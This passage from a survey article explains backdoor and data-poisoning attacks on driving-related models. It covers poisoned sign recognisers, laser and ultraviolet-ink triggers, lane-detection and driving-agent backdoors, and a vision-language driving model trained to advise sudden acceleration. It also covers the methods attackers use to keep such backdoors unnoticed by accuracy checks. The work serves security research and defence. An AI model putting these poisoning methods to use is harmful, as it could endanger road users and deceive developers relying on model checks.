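### A dishonest training contractor

Training a large network can take weeks of computation, so many developers pay someone else to do it. Gu and colleagues imagine a customer who sends a contractor the training images and a description of the network, including the number and size of its layers. The contractor returns the weights, and the customer checks the model's accuracy on images that the contractor hasn't seen.

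The contractor has to make a single network of the agreed structure both recognise signs and respond to the trigger. Adding a second network to detect only the trigger and override the first would be easiest, but the customer would notice the extra layers. Gu and colleagues trained a single network to do both by adding poisoned images to its training set.

The researchers first tried the method on handwritten digits, with one bright pixel in a corner as the trigger. They built a separate model for each of the 90 ways to mislabel one digit as another. Every model gave the attacker's label to at least 99.9% of triggered images, while errors on ordinary digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points. The attack still worked when poisoned images made up only 10% of the training set. In some cases the researchers had to adjust training settings, such as the step size, before the network would learn,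 which a contractor can do but someone who only contributes data can't.

For road signs, the researchers used the Faster R-CNN detector and 8,612 images of American signs. They chose three triggers, each about the size of a Post-it note: a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower. The dataset records a box around every sign, so a program could paste the trigger near the bottom of the sign and scale it to fit. It couldn't tilt the trigger to match the sign, because the dataset doesn't record angles. They relabelled the altered stop signs as speed-limit signs, added them to the training set and retrained the network, once for each trigger.

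| Share of signs | Honest model | Yellow square | Bomb | Flower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean stop signs read correctly | 89.7% | 87.8% | 88.4% | 89.9% |
| Clean speed limits read correctly | 88.3% | 82.9% | 76.3% | 84.7% |
| Clean warning signs read correctly | 91.0% | 93.3% | 91.4% | 93.1% |
| Average clean accuracy | 90.0% | 89.3% | 87.1% | 90.2% |
| Stop signs with the trigger read as speed limits | not reported | 90.3% | 94.2% | 93.7% |

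The tampered models' average accuracies are all within three points of the honest model's, so a customer who looked only at the average would probably accept any of them. But the bomb model's accuracy on speed limit signs was 12 points lower than the honest model's, and a customer who checked each sign type separately might reject it.

All of these triggers were digital. The real Post-it note appeared on a sign in a single photograph, which the yellow-square model classified as a speed limit with 95% confidence. This shows that a physical trigger can work when photographed, but not how the attack depends on distance, angle or light.

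### Was it the backdoor or the note?

Gu and colleagues also tested the clean model on signs with the yellow square pasted on, to measure how many errors the square causes without a backdoor. They compared its results with those of another backdoored model, which they had trained to give a random wrong label to any sign with a yellow square.

| Average accuracy | Clean signs | Signs with a yellow square |
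|---|---|---|
| Honest model | 90.0% | 82.0% |
| Tampered model | 86.4% | 1.3% |

The square lowered the clean model's accuracy by 8 points because it covered and cluttered the sign. It lowered the tampered model's accuracy by 85 points. The two models have the same structure and were tested on the same images, so the other 77 points must come from the poisoned training.

The detector had only three categories, so a model that the square had merely confused would still guess correctly about a third of the time, rather than 1.3%. The tampered model put more than 98% of the signs into one of the two wrong categories. It could avoid the correct answer that consistently only if it still distinguished the types of sign underneath the square.

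The researchers did not report the same control for the attacks that turn stop signs into speed limits, but their figures give a minimum for the backdoor's effect with the yellow square. The clean model classified 81.3% of stop signs with a yellow square correctly, so it mistook at most 18.7% for speed limits. The backdoored model mistook 90.3% for speed limits, so the backdoor accounts for at least 70 percentage points of that rate. There are no clean-model figures for the bomb or the flower.

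### Neurons for the trigger, and a move to Sweden

In the digit models, a few filters in the first layer responded specifically to the trigger. The sign models had no such filters, probably because the signs and their triggers appeared at many sizes and angles. But in the last convolutional layer, Gu and colleagues found three groups of neurons that became active only when the yellow square was in the picture. The square did not affect the other neurons in that layer.

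Developers often reuse the convolutional layers of a downloaded network and retrain only the layers after them. This practice, called transfer learning, saves time because the reused layers already detect useful shapes. If the neurons that detect the trigger are in the reused layers, retraining won't remove them.

The researchers tested this by adapting their backdoored model from American signs to Swedish ones. They kept its convolutional layers, replaced the final layers with new ones for five categories of Swedish sign, and trained the new layers only on clean Swedish images. They did the same with an American model without a backdoor.

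| Swedish model made from | Clean signs | Signs with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Honest American model | 72.7% | 70.2% |
| Tampered American model | 74.9% | 61.6% |
| Tampered model, trigger neurons strengthened 20 times | 68.3% | 45.1% |
| Tampered model, trigger neurons strengthened 100 times | 59.4% | 30.8% |

The trigger lowered the honest model's accuracy by 2.5 points and the tampered model's by 13.3, so the backdoor survived, but it was much weaker than before. The Swedish model still read most signs with the trigger correctly, and the attacker could not choose the wrong label for the rest because the developer had trained the final layers from scratch. The tampered model was slightly more accurate than the honest one on clean signs, so a developer choosing between them on that basis would have picked the tampered one.

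An attacker can make the backdoor stronger before publishing the model by multiplying the weights that feed the trigger neurons. Multiplying them by 20 made accuracy 25 points lower than the honest model's on triggered signs, but also more than 4 points lower on clean signs. A developer comparing several downloads might therefore choose a different one.

### Poisoning with correct labels

A person checking the training set would probably notice stop signs labelled as speed limits. In *A New Backdoor Attack in CNNs by Training Set Corruption*, Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019) avoid this problem by altering only images that already have the label they want. They add a faint pattern to some of the pictures of real 50 km/h signs and leave the labels unchanged, so the network learns to associate the pattern with "50". The attacker later adds the same pattern to a different sign to make the network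 classify it as a 50 km/h limit.

Planting a backdoor with correctly labelled pictures is harder than using wrong labels. If a stop sign with the trigger on it is labelled "speed limit", only the trigger can explain the label, so the network has to learn it. When a picture of a 50 km/h sign is labelled "50", the network can learn from the number on the sign and ignore the trigger. The attacker therefore has to alter many pictures of that sign. Altering too many would make the network depend on the trigger and stop recognising ordinary 50 km/h signs.

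For road signs, Barni and colleagues used faint vertical stripes. In an image with $m$ columns, they changed the brightness of the pixel in row $i$ and column $j$ by

$$v(i,j) = \Delta \sin\!\left(\frac{2\pi j f}{m}\right)$$

with $f = 6$, which gives six light and six dark bands, and $\Delta = 20$ during training. They describe these stripes as almost invisible. The stripes could be stronger at the time of the attack, since nobody inspects those images beforehand.

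In one experiment, researchers trained a small classifier on 16 types of German sign after adding stripes to 20% of the images of one type, the target. The classifier's accuracy on clean images stayed above 95% for every type. The researchers repeated the experiment with four different targets. With the weakest stripes they tried at the time of the attack, the success rate ranged from 26% to 73%, depending on the target. With the strongest, it ranged from 78% to 93%. These figures overstate the attack's overall success because they average only the seven sign types that were easiest to change. The stripes also cover the whole image, including the background, so an attacker could not reproduce them by putting something on a real sign.

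Barni and colleagues say that the attacker has to corrupt about ten times as large a share of the images as in an attack with wrong labels, but that share covers only one sign type. Each type had about 1,000 training images, so they altered roughly 200 of the 16,000 images in the whole set, or a little over 1%.

An attacker who only supplies data also can't choose the network the victim trains. Wu, Liu and colleagues compared seven poisoning methods on four networks in *FRBAT*, a 2026 AAAI paper, with 5% of the training images poisoned. One method, which hides the trigger in the image's frequencies, succeeded on 100% of German signs with ResNet-18 but on only 0.3% with MobileNet-V2. A visible patch like the yellow square was more dependable, but its success still varied from 88% to 94% on German signs and from 53% to 79% on Belgian ones. The striped pattern succeeded on at least 87% of signs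 in every combination of network and dataset. That result may not apply to the version of the striped pattern attack with correct labels, since the paper's general set-up gives every poisoned image the attacker's label.

### Triggers that a camera can see

A digitally pasted trigger always has the right size, colour and sharpness, but a physical one doesn't. According to *Robust Backdoor Attacks on Object Detection in Real World* (2023), earlier backdoors in detectors were effective only in digital tests. The paper varies the trigger's size with the object's and trains the detector on the physical distortions that hide the trigger best. RP2 also had to allow for changing views, but did so by adjusting the sticker's pattern. Here the pattern can stay simple because the model learns to recognise it under different conditions.

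In *On the Credibility of Backdoor Attacks Against Object Detectors*, Doan, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) note that most earlier evidence came from classifiers and digital tests. They tested several types of detector in the physical world. In their demonstrations, a physical trigger makes detectors read both Give Way signs and 80 km/h signs as 110 km/h. Their dataset page, *MORPHING backdoor attack method and in the wild test dataset*, also shows attacks that hide stop, Give Way, Keep Left and other signs. Planted backdoors can therefore change a sign's label or hide the sign in models that must also locate it, which researchers could not establish using cropped images.

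The trigger can also be an everyday object. *DETOUR* (2026) uses a mug and trains the detector on several views of it, so that the mug works from different sides and anywhere in the picture. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Cloaking Backdoor Attacks on Object Detector in Real-World* (2025) uses T-shirts and hats, and provides about 11,800 annotated images for testing them. When a person is near the chosen T-shirt, the detector no longer draws a box around them. Such objects attract no attention, but anybody might own the same mug or shirt and set off the backdoor by accident, which could lead the developer to discover it.

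### Laser spots and invisible ink

An attacker who uses a light as the trigger can choose when to activate the backdoor. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *LaserGuider*, used the visible spot from a laser pointer. They drew simulated spots on a small share of the training images and gave those images the label they wanted. They did not need to control the training, although they assume that an attacker may know which type of network the victim uses. They tested the models on photographs of real signs with real laser spots. The attacks succeeded on 90.5%, 93.2% and 95.3% of the photographs for three kinds of spot that differed in colour and shape.

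In the infrared laser experiments on unpoisoned models, a program had to search for a spot that worked, whereas poisoning lets the attacker choose the kind of spot in advance. Xu and colleagues still used a computer search to adjust the simulated spots and make the backdoor more effective, but this search takes place before training and doesn't have to be repeated for each sign.

People can notice a visible laser and may trace it to its source. Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *FIGhost*, instead painted signs with ink that is transparent until an ultraviolet lamp makes it glow red. They studied graffiti on real signs and chose a simple heart as the least suspicious shape. Their formula for its size gives a heart about 10 centimetres wide on a square sign 60 centimetres wide. A mark that small is unlikely to cause many errors just by covering part of the sign.

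To prepare the models for different conditions, the researchers photographed the glowing ink hearts at several distances and light levels and used a video program to generate the stages in between. They then pasted the hearts onto training images and trained two detectors and two vision-language models. In this scenario, the attacker controls the whole training process and publishes the finished model for others to download.

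For the physical test, the researchers took 104 photographs with a phone 5 metres from the sign. Depending on the model and dataset, the backdoor hid a real sign in 94% to 100% of cases, made a blank sign look like a stop sign in 94% to 99%, and changed another sign into a stop sign in 96% to 100%. The detectors' accuracy on clean images fell by an average of only 0.14 points. The attack succeeded much less often when the camera was more than 20 metres away, because the sign became too small in the picture. A car that needs a long distance to brake may therefore have read the sign correctly before the backdoor takes effect, although Yuan and colleagues argue that the drop doesn't matter because a car decides only once it is close.

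Wu and colleagues tested a similar ink, which glows green, and needed much less access. They poisoned 5% of the training images and assumed no knowledge of the model. In outdoor tests at distances of 1 to 4 metres, their attack worked much better at night than by day. They explain that the ultraviolet beam spreads out as the lamp moves away, so in daylight the ink's glow soon becomes too faint. At 30 mph, a car covers 4 metres in about 0.3 seconds, so these tests are weak evidence of how the attack would affect an approaching car. Yuan and colleagues had better results at 5 metres, but in lighting of 1,000 lux, which is much dimmer than direct sunlight.

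### Lanes and other drivers

Lane detection, which finds the painted lines on the road, often affects steering more directly than sign recognition does. Liao, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection*, planted backdoors that make the detected lines disappear, shift sideways by 60 pixels or rotate by 9 degrees.

The attacker poisons 10% of the training images and knows which type of lane detector the victim will train. The attacker uses gradients from an unpoisoned copy of that detector to find where in each image a small change would affect the output most. An image generator then adds a patch of mud or a traffic cone there, and the attacker changes the labels of the lane lines. An evasion attacker can use the same kind of gradients to design a sticker. Computing the trigger positions helped moderately. For the sideways shift on one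 detector, the success rate was 74% with computed positions and 69% with random ones.

The researchers then placed real cones on four closed roads and photographed 100 scenes by day and by night. The sideways shift had a 57% success rate. This is probably the share of points on the lane lines, since they count a point as a success if it lies within 20 pixels of where the attacker wanted it. The digital figure of 74% is for mud and the physical figure is for cones, so printing, cameras and daylight may not explain the whole difference. When the researchers added simulated rain, blur or obstructions to the photographs, the success rate fell to between 45% and 49%. That is a loss of about a fifth of the successes, though the researchers call the drops slight.

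A trigger can also be the movements of other cars rather than an object. In *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2025) trained simulated driving programs on recorded drives, 10% of which they had poisoned. When two cars overtook on both sides at once, the tampered program suddenly turned left. On the easiest roads, it completed every drive without the trigger and failed every drive with it. A more complicated manoeuvre, with one car braking and another overtaking, made it fail on only 56% of drives on the hardest roads.

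At first, similar but harmless traffic, such as a single car overtaking, also set off the backdoor, and the programs failed on 78% to 100% of these drives. Adding recordings of such near misses with the correct response reduced the failures to at most 13%. This shows that a backdoor can depend on a precise combination of events, but only if the attacker also provides examples of what should not trigger it. The evidence comes only from a simulator that gives the program processed information about nearby cars, so it doesn't test whether a real car's sensors would detect the pattern.

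The main comparison also leaves out the control that Gu and colleagues ran with the yellow square. It shows how the program without a backdoor performs in ordinary traffic, but not how it performs when the attackers' cars carry out the manoeuvre. That program might also fail on some of those drives, but such failures would hardly explain a failure rate of 100% on the easiest roads.

### Models that give driving advice

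Vision-language models could give a car general advice, such as to slow down, and separate software would turn that advice into steering and braking. In *Physical Backdoor Attack can Jeopardize Driving with Vision-Large-Language Models*, Ni, Ye and colleagues (2024) trained such a model to advise sudden acceleration whenever a red balloon is in view.

The researchers started with 3,000 street photographs. They used an image-editing program to add a balloon to each one and a language model to rewrite the driving advice so that it recommended accelerating. They then trained the victim model on both the altered photographs and the originals, each with its own advice. These pairs teach the model to change its advice only when it sees a balloon. When trained without the originals, the model recommended accelerating for at least 96% of photographs without a balloon.

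Ni and colleagues tested the backdoored model on 100 real photographs of people holding balloons, and it advised sudden acceleration for 92% of them. Its scores on two standard visual question-answering tests fell by less than half a point, so those tests would be unlikely to reveal the backdoor.

Ordinary driving might reveal the backdoor, however, because the model also recommended acceleration for some photographs without a balloon. The paper gives the rate as 1.1% in one place and 0.3% in another. If a car queried the model once a second, it would receive a dangerous recommendation about every 90 seconds at the higher rate, or every five and a half minutes at the lower. A developer would probably notice that in testing. Using a traffic cone as the trigger for sudden braking gave the highest false alarm rate, 3.7%, perhaps because ordinary street photographs already contain cones.

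The researchers did not connect the model to a car, so the experiment shows that the model can produce dangerous text but not that a car would act on it. The car's planning software might reject an instruction to accelerate towards a pedestrian.

More recent attacks use other triggers and sometimes less data. *Natural Reflection Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Model for Autonomous Driving* (2025) uses reflections. *Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving* (2026) combines graffiti with a trigger based on a change of language, and reports an average success rate of 90% and no false alarms with 2.5% of the training data poisoned. In the ink experiments by Yuan and colleagues, one model's answer included the number 100 from a speed limit sign but also advice to stop the car. A reasonable-looking explanation therefore doesn't prove that the model based its advice on the sign.

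### How much access does an attacker need?

The attacks differ most in the amount of control they assume.

| Attack | What the attacker alters | Other access or knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow square, Gu and colleagues | Training images and labels | Runs the whole training process |
| Stripes, Barni and colleagues | 20% of one sign type, labels unchanged | No knowledge of the network, but has to add the stripes to the digital image during the attack |
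| Laser spot, Xu and colleagues | A small share of images and their labels | May know the type of network |
| Green ink, Wu and colleagues | 5% of images and their labels | None before the attack, then access to the sign |
| Red ink, Yuan and colleagues | Training images, labels and answers | Runs the whole training process, then access to the sign |
| Mud or cone, Liao and colleagues | 10% of images and their labels | Knows the type of network |
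| Other cars, Chen and colleagues | 10% of recorded drives, including the driver's actions | Controls one or more cars on the road |
| Balloon, Ni and colleagues | 3,000 edited photographs and answers | Has the model's weights and retrains it |

In a dataset of a million images, 5% is 50,000. A company that labels the whole dataset could easily reach that number, whereas an outsider who contributes occasional pictures would struggle to. Chen and colleagues point out that developers of driving datasets rely on outside labellers. The developers of nuScenes and PandaSet credit the company Scale AI for labels, and those of BDD100K used workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Outside labellers therefore have the necessary access, but this doesn't show that any of them has misused it.

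### What is known about exposure

Attackers can also plant backdoors in finished models that other people download. In 2017, Gu and colleagues examined the Caffe Model Zoo, then the most popular collection of ready-made networks, which listed 39 models. Many entries included a hash, a short code that is computed from a file and changes if anyone alters the file. But 22 of the linked model pages had no hash, so users could not check whether those downloads had been altered.

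One popular model, with 49 stars, had a hash that did not match the file. None of the 24 comments on its page mentioned the mismatch, which suggests that users didn't check their downloads. The mismatch isn't evidence of an attack, and Gu and colleagues suspect that the publisher updated the model and forgot to update the hash. An attacker could also have edited the Zoo's wiki to point to a tampered model with a matching hash. The researchers recommend digital signatures, which would show who published a file but not whether the publisher trained the model honestly.

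Reports of "malicious models" can refer to a different problem. Some model file formats can contain code that runs when a user opens the file. Such code might steal passwords or take over the computer, while the network in the file may still read every sign correctly. A backdoor in the weights consists only of numbers, so a scanner that looks for malicious code won't find it, and switching to a file format that can't contain code won't remove it. Finding malicious code in a model file is therefore not evidence of a backdoor in the network, though the same attacker could add both.

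The experiments don't show whether anyone has put a backdoored driving model into use, because the researchers planted these backdoors themselves. A car that misreads a sign with a note on it wouldn't be enough proof either. The note might have covered something important, as it sometimes did for the honestly trained model in 2017, or the model might have learned an accidental trigger from clean data, like the tennis ball in ImageNet. To confirm a planted backdoor, an investigator would need evidence of tampering with the training data or process, or at least an honestly trained version of the same model that reads the sign correctly with the note in place.

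## Direct comparisons of power and targeting

The table compares what a sticker designer and someone planting a backdoor each need, and what each gets in return.

| | Computed sticker | Planted backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Access needed | The model's weights, many queries to it, or a similar model to practise on; then the sign | Training data, training code or the model itself; then, usually, the sign |
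| Moment of attack | After the model goes into use | Before the model goes into use, and again when the trigger appears |
| Who chooses the pattern | A search program, within limits that the attacker sets | The attacker |
| Reach across signs | Usually one sign type; universal patterns give less control | Every sign type that the attacker covers in training |
| Reach across models | Partial, if the sticker transfers | Only models that learn from the tampered data or code, or that developers build from the tampered model |
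| Control of the wrong label | Good with access to the model, uncertain without it | Good if the model learns the backdoor |
| Smallest workable pattern | Depends on the model; road tests have mostly used visible stickers | One pixel in digital tests; a mark the size of a Post-it note on real signs |
| What ends the attack | Removing the sticker, or changing the model enough | Repairing or replacing the model; removing a trigger protects only that sign |

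Neither attack is better in every row, so ranking them depends on which rows matter most. Gu and colleagues emphasise the choice of pattern, while Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov emphasise access.

### Free choice of trigger or easier access?

Gu and colleagues compared their backdoor with the RP2 stickers in a footnote, noting that the freedom to choose a trigger could make it less noticeable than a computed sticker. This supports a good argument that backdoors are more powerful, though they don't say so outright. A yellow sticky note used as a trigger needs no colour-accurate printing and no search over camera angles. Anyone can buy one, and a driver who sees it has little reason to suspect an attack.

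BadNets also predicted that backdoors would outlast adversarial examples, which it describes as "bugs in non-malicious models" that researchers might one day fix. A backdoor relies on a network's intended ability to recognise a feature and respond to it. A training method that stopped a network from learning "yellow square means speed limit" might also stop it from learning "red octagon means stop". Researchers were still fooling detectors with new patches in 2026, so the prediction remains untested.

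Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov reply that a simple pattern backdoor has the same effect as an adversarial patch "but in a strictly inferior threat model". A threat model is a set of assumptions about what an attacker can do. The patch designer only has to observe the model, not change it. This objection works well against Gu and colleagues' scenario of a dishonest contractor. A contractor who has the finished weights could use them to compute a patch and return a model without a backdoor, leaving no tampering to discover.

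Some backdoor attackers can change a model without being able to observe it, so backdoor attackers in general are not strictly more powerful than sticker attackers. A company that labels images may never see the weights. In the main attack that Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov propose, the attacker alters the code that computes the loss and never sees the training data or the finished model. That attacker could plant a backdoor in the model but couldn't compute a patch from its weights.

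### Smaller triggers and more complex behaviour

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov credit backdoors with some advantages, including that they can use very small triggers. They briefly retrained an ImageNet classifier so that changing a single pixel would produce the label "hen". The backdoor worked on 99% of images, and accuracy on unmodified images fell only from 69.1% to 68.9%. A nine-pixel pattern worked equally often with no loss of accuracy.

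A single-pixel trigger is less useful on a road, where the size of any mark in the image changes as the car approaches. A physical trigger has to be larger, but the attacker can still choose an ordinary object. The same researchers used a toy Android figure, which they represented with green and yellow rectangles during training and tested with photographs taken at a zoo. The model's accuracy on clean images was 68.7%.

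Backdoors can also do more than produce one fixed wrong label. Gu and colleagues trained a digit recogniser to add one to any digit that carried the trigger, so that it read a 3 as a 4 and a 7 as an 8. It gave the intended wrong answer on more than 99% of triggered images. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov built a model that read two-digit numbers, but added the digits when the image contained one pattern and multiplied them when it contained another, with about 95% accuracy for each operation. Another of their models counted the faces in a photograph, but with one pixel switched off it identified four particular people with 62% accuracy.

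Evasion can redirect a model to a different task too, but in the example that Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov cite, the alteration covered almost 90% of the image, which is impossible with a few stickers. A backdoored sign recogniser could in principle add 20 to every speed limit it read when one small mark was present, although these experiments didn't test road signs.

Evasion always requires someone to change what the camera sees, but some backdoors work on inputs the attacker hasn't changed. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov trained a model to classify any film review that mentioned the director Ed Wood as positive. It did so for 98% of such reviews, compared with 53% without the backdoor, and its overall accuracy hardly changed. The reviewers triggered the backdoor without knowing it. On a road, the trigger could be a shopfront next to one particular stop sign, and the attacker would never have to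 go there.

If an attacker has the model's weights and wants a visible patch to cause one wrong label, a backdoor adds little except the freedom to choose the patch's pattern. It helps much more if the attacker can't see the finished model, or wants a tiny trigger or complicated behaviour.

### Changing the image and the model together

Some attackers can do both. Pang, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *A Tale of Evil Twins*, studied an attacker who alters an image and a model together so that the model gives the image a chosen wrong label. In the notation used earlier, their attack looks for

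$$\min_{x,\,\Theta}\; L\big(F_\Theta(x),\, y^*\big) + \lambda\,\ell_f(x) + \nu\,\ell_s(\Theta)$$

The term $\ell_f$ measures how much the attacker changes the image, and $\ell_s$ is the share of other images whose labels change as a side effect. If $\nu$ is very large, the attacker leaves the model alone, and the attack becomes ordinary evasion. A very large $\lambda$ keeps the image unchanged, so the attacker has to rely entirely on poisoning the model. Between these extremes, the program alternates between adjusting the image and retraining the model, usually for fewer than 20 rounds.

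The researchers used four image collections: CIFAR-10, a 20-class subset of ImageNet, photographs of skin lesions, and GTSRB, which covers 43 types of German road sign. Before any tampering, their sign classifier was 99.12% accurate. On each collection, they attacked 1,000 randomly chosen test images, with a random wrong label as the target for each.

When an attack combined evasion with poisoning, a small change to the image greatly reduced the side effects of poisoning on the model. On road signs, the attack had to produce the wrong label with 90% confidence. Allowing 5% of the image change that evasion alone would need cut the side effects by more than 48 percentage points relative to poisoning alone. In the other direction, accepting 10% of the side effects of poisoning on CIFAR-10 reduced the necessary image change by 37 points.

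These percentages make the benefit for road signs look larger than it is. Poisoning alone lowered the sign classifier's accuracy by 0.27 points, so removing about half of that loss recovers roughly 0.13 points. A customer checking clean accuracy would probably miss either loss. The benefit matters more on the ImageNet subset, where poisoning alone lowered accuracy by 3.83 points.

Pang and colleagues explain the trade-off geometrically. Poisoning makes the decision boundary bulge out around the target image, and other images inside the bulge change label too. If the attacker first moves the image a fraction $z$ of the way to the boundary, the bulge can be lower by the same fraction. For a shallow dome in $d$ dimensions, their formula implies that the volume shrinks to roughly

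$$(1-z)^{(d+1)/2}$$

of its original size. With $d = 50$ and $z = 0.05$, only about 27% of the volume remains. Real images have thousands of dimensions, for which the formula predicts that almost nothing would remain, yet about half the side effects remained in the road-sign test. The dome explains why the trade is favourable but doesn't predict its size.

The two kinds of change also strengthened each other. On the skin photographs, the researchers limited each change to 20% of what that attack would need on its own. Evasion alone produced an average confidence of about 25% in the wrong label, and poisoning alone produced about 40%. Together they produced more than 80%, which is more than the sum of the two.

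The combined attack also withstood a defence that retrains the model on adversarial examples. After this retraining, ordinary evasion succeeded on the skin photographs less than 40% of the time, even with its largest permitted change, while the combined attack succeeded almost 80% of the time with changes at least 30 times smaller. For road signs, the researchers gave both attacks the same maximum change, so those results don't show that the combined attack can succeed with smaller changes.

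Those experiments gave each target image its own alteration, whereas a backdoor uses one trigger on many images. Pang and colleagues therefore also improved TrojanNN, an earlier backdoor attack that fixes the trigger's shape, computes its colours and then retrains the model. The new version repeatedly alternates between adjusting the trigger and adjusting the model. On road signs, with a square trigger 40% as wide as the image and 70% transparent, their version raised the success rate by 39 percentage points.

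This is the most direct comparison of the two attacks on the same models and images. It shows that an attacker with full access doesn't have to choose between them, but that access must include the model's weights, control over its training, and a way to alter the input. All the tests were digital, so they don't show whether a camera would preserve such finely matched changes.

### Triggers in models that nobody tampered with

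In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022), Tao, Wang and colleagues argue that an attacker may not need to plant a backdoor because ordinary models already have some. They searched 56 normally trained models from the internet and found 315 "natural backdoors", with at least one in every model. In one ImageNet classifier, a patch of about 22 by 22 pixels, or 0.9% of the picture, produced the same wrong label on 93.82% of 50,000 test images.

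They compared this patch with a trigger that had been planted in another model and covered 4.6% of the picture, and concluded that the natural patch was easier to exploit. But the people who planted that trigger could have chosen a smaller one. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov planted a trigger of a single pixel, while the natural patch contains about 480.

Tao and colleagues define a backdoor by the model's behaviour, regardless of how that behaviour arose. The model must be accurate on ordinary inputs, and one fixed rule for altering images must make it assign the attacker's label to most images of a class. People must still recognise the altered images as belonging to their original class. Some evasion attacks therefore count as backdoors under this definition, such as a sticker that would make a model with no planted backdoor read most stop signs as Speed Limit 45.

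They distinguish natural backdoors from universal perturbations, which they describe as faint and without a chosen target label. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov define universal perturbations more broadly, including visible patches with a chosen label. Under this broader definition, the natural patch triggers are adversarial patches. The finding still matters because it shows how common and how small such patches can be in models without planted backdoors.

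Natural triggers can also work on more than one model. Tao and colleagues designed triggers using three CIFAR-10 classifiers together, then tested them on other classifiers trained on the same data. Most succeeded more than 70% of the time, although one that changed the overall style of the picture succeeded only about half the time on some models. The researchers conclude that the dataset is the main cause. A planted trigger doesn't transfer this way, because a model trained without the poisoned images hasn't learned to respond to it.

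However, an attacker can't find every kind of trigger in a model without a planted backdoor. Tao and colleagues searched 20 such CIFAR-10 classifiers, and the best patches they found had an average success rate of 88%. The average was only 31.5% for triggers that slightly warp the picture, although other researchers have successfully planted triggers of this kind. The search could find colours and shapes to which the models were already sensitive, but the models had learned little that a slight warp could exploit.

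Models with planted backdoors also respond to much cruder patterns. In *Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken*, Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2020) made new triggers for poisoned classifiers without knowing the originals. They used noise and a denoising program to make each classifier less sensitive to faint changes, then altered images until the label changed. The altered images contained patches of strong colour. A person cut out one of these patches, or copied its colour into a plain square, and pasted the patch or square onto other images.

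On one poisoned five-class model, the best new trigger succeeded on 89.2% of images, compared with 72.6% for the original trigger. Five volunteers who knew some machine learning but had no experience with backdoors then tried the method. Their patches worked on 97% of images in poisoned models and 6% in clean ones. Tao and colleagues' patches show that clean models have strong triggers too, but finding them took a precise computer search, while a rough copy of a colour was often enough for a poisoned model.

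The same result weakens the claim that a backdoor gives its author exclusive control, because anyone with the finished model may be able to make another trigger. Sun and colleagues studied only patch triggers, and a person had to judge which colours looked suspicious, so their method may not work on models whose trigger is warping or a change to the whole image.

"Natural" has a different meaning in Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues' *Natural Backdoor Datasets* (2022). They searched public image collections for everyday objects that often appear beside other objects. They built a network linking types of objects that appear together, then picked well-connected ones as triggers. Jeans, for example, often appear in pictures of motorcycles, guitars and skateboards.

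Objects already present in training photographs aren't triggers until someone changes the labels. Wenger and colleagues relabelled pictures containing a chosen object and trained models on data in which a fifth of the pictures were relabelled. On one collection, the models labelled 72% of clean pictures correctly and gave the attacker's label to 68% of pictures with the trigger. Models without a backdoor scored 79% and 0% on the same measures. The backdoor was planted even though the photographs were natural, so an attacker who can edit labels but not pictures could use the same method.

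Trigger-like patterns in models that nobody has tampered with therefore make adversarial patches and planted backdoors harder to tell apart by behaviour, but their origins still differ. Tao and colleagues say that a planted backdoor requires malicious tampering and a natural one does not. This difference matters to an investigator deciding whether to fix a training method or look for a culprit.

The US intelligence research agency IARPA faced the same problem in its TrojAI programme, which funded teams to detect planted backdoors. The summary of the programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* by Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), says that "natural trojans" make it harder to distinguish a flawed model from an attacked one. A later chapter uses the term "natural vulnerabilities" instead, because "trojan" implies that someone intended harm. In most rounds of the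 programme, at least half of the teams misjudged between 4% and 14% of the clean models. Natural vulnerabilities may have caused some of these errors, according to the report, but more analysis is needed to establish whether the misjudged models have any.

### One stop sign, two attackers

Suppose two people want cars of a certain make to classify a stop sign as a speed limit sign. One is an outsider with a printer, and the other works for a company that supplies the carmaker with labelled training images.

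An attacker with no access to the model's training can photograph the sign, download a similar recogniser, compute a sticker that makes it classify the sign as a speed limit, then print the sticker and put it up. They can't use an ordinary yellow sticky note, because the model hasn't been trained to respond to one. They also can't know in advance whether the sticker will fool the target model, and making an unknown model output "speed limit" is harder than making it output any wrong label.

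The supplier has to act much earlier. They paste yellow squares onto some pictures of stop signs, label the pictures "speed limit" and deliver them with the rest. They don't need to know the model's weights. If the carmaker trains on the pictures and the model learns to link the square with that label, anyone with a yellow note can set off the backdoor at any similar stop sign. But a colleague may notice the labels, or the carmaker may choose a network that doesn't learn the trigger well. The supplier also can't affect a car already on the road unless the car receives an update trained on the new data.

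Some invented numbers show what the choice depends on. If the poisoned pictures have a 30% chance of producing a working backdoor, and the note then works at 90% of stop signs, the supplier's overall chance at a given sign is

$$0.3 \times 0.9 = 27\%$$

A sticker with a 10% chance of producing the intended wrong label would be worse than the supplier's backdoor, which has a 27% chance, and a sticker with a 60% chance would be better. The sticker's chance could rise sharply if the outsider obtained the weights of the car's model, since RP2 produced its target label in most photographs when its designers had full access to the model. The supplier's chance would stay at 27%, because it depends on the training process.

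The averages also leave out a difference in risk. The supplier's backdoor either works in nearly every car with that model or fails in all of them. The outsider can try another sticker if one fails, but each one has to stay intact on a real sign until a car passes. If a road worker removes a yellow note, the supplier's accomplice can replace it without computing anything. The carmaker could retrain the model to remove the backdoor, but would probably plant it again if the poisoned pictures were still in the dataset.

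An outsider may be able to supply training data without working for the carmaker. Goldblum and colleagues note that people can leave corrupted pictures on the web for automated collectors to find. But if the carmaker adds its own labels, a stop sign with a yellow square will probably be labeled "stop", which teaches the model to ignore the square. The outsider would need a method that works with correct labels, such as the striped pattern, and would have to get many altered pictures into the dataset.

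An attacker with no influence over training can't plant a backdoor, so the sticker is the stronger attack. A supplier who can't see the model but can get bad labels past the carmaker's checks would likely have better control over both the trigger and the wrong label with a backdoor. A contractor who trains the model could use either attack or combine them.

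## Tests on production cars and reports from the road

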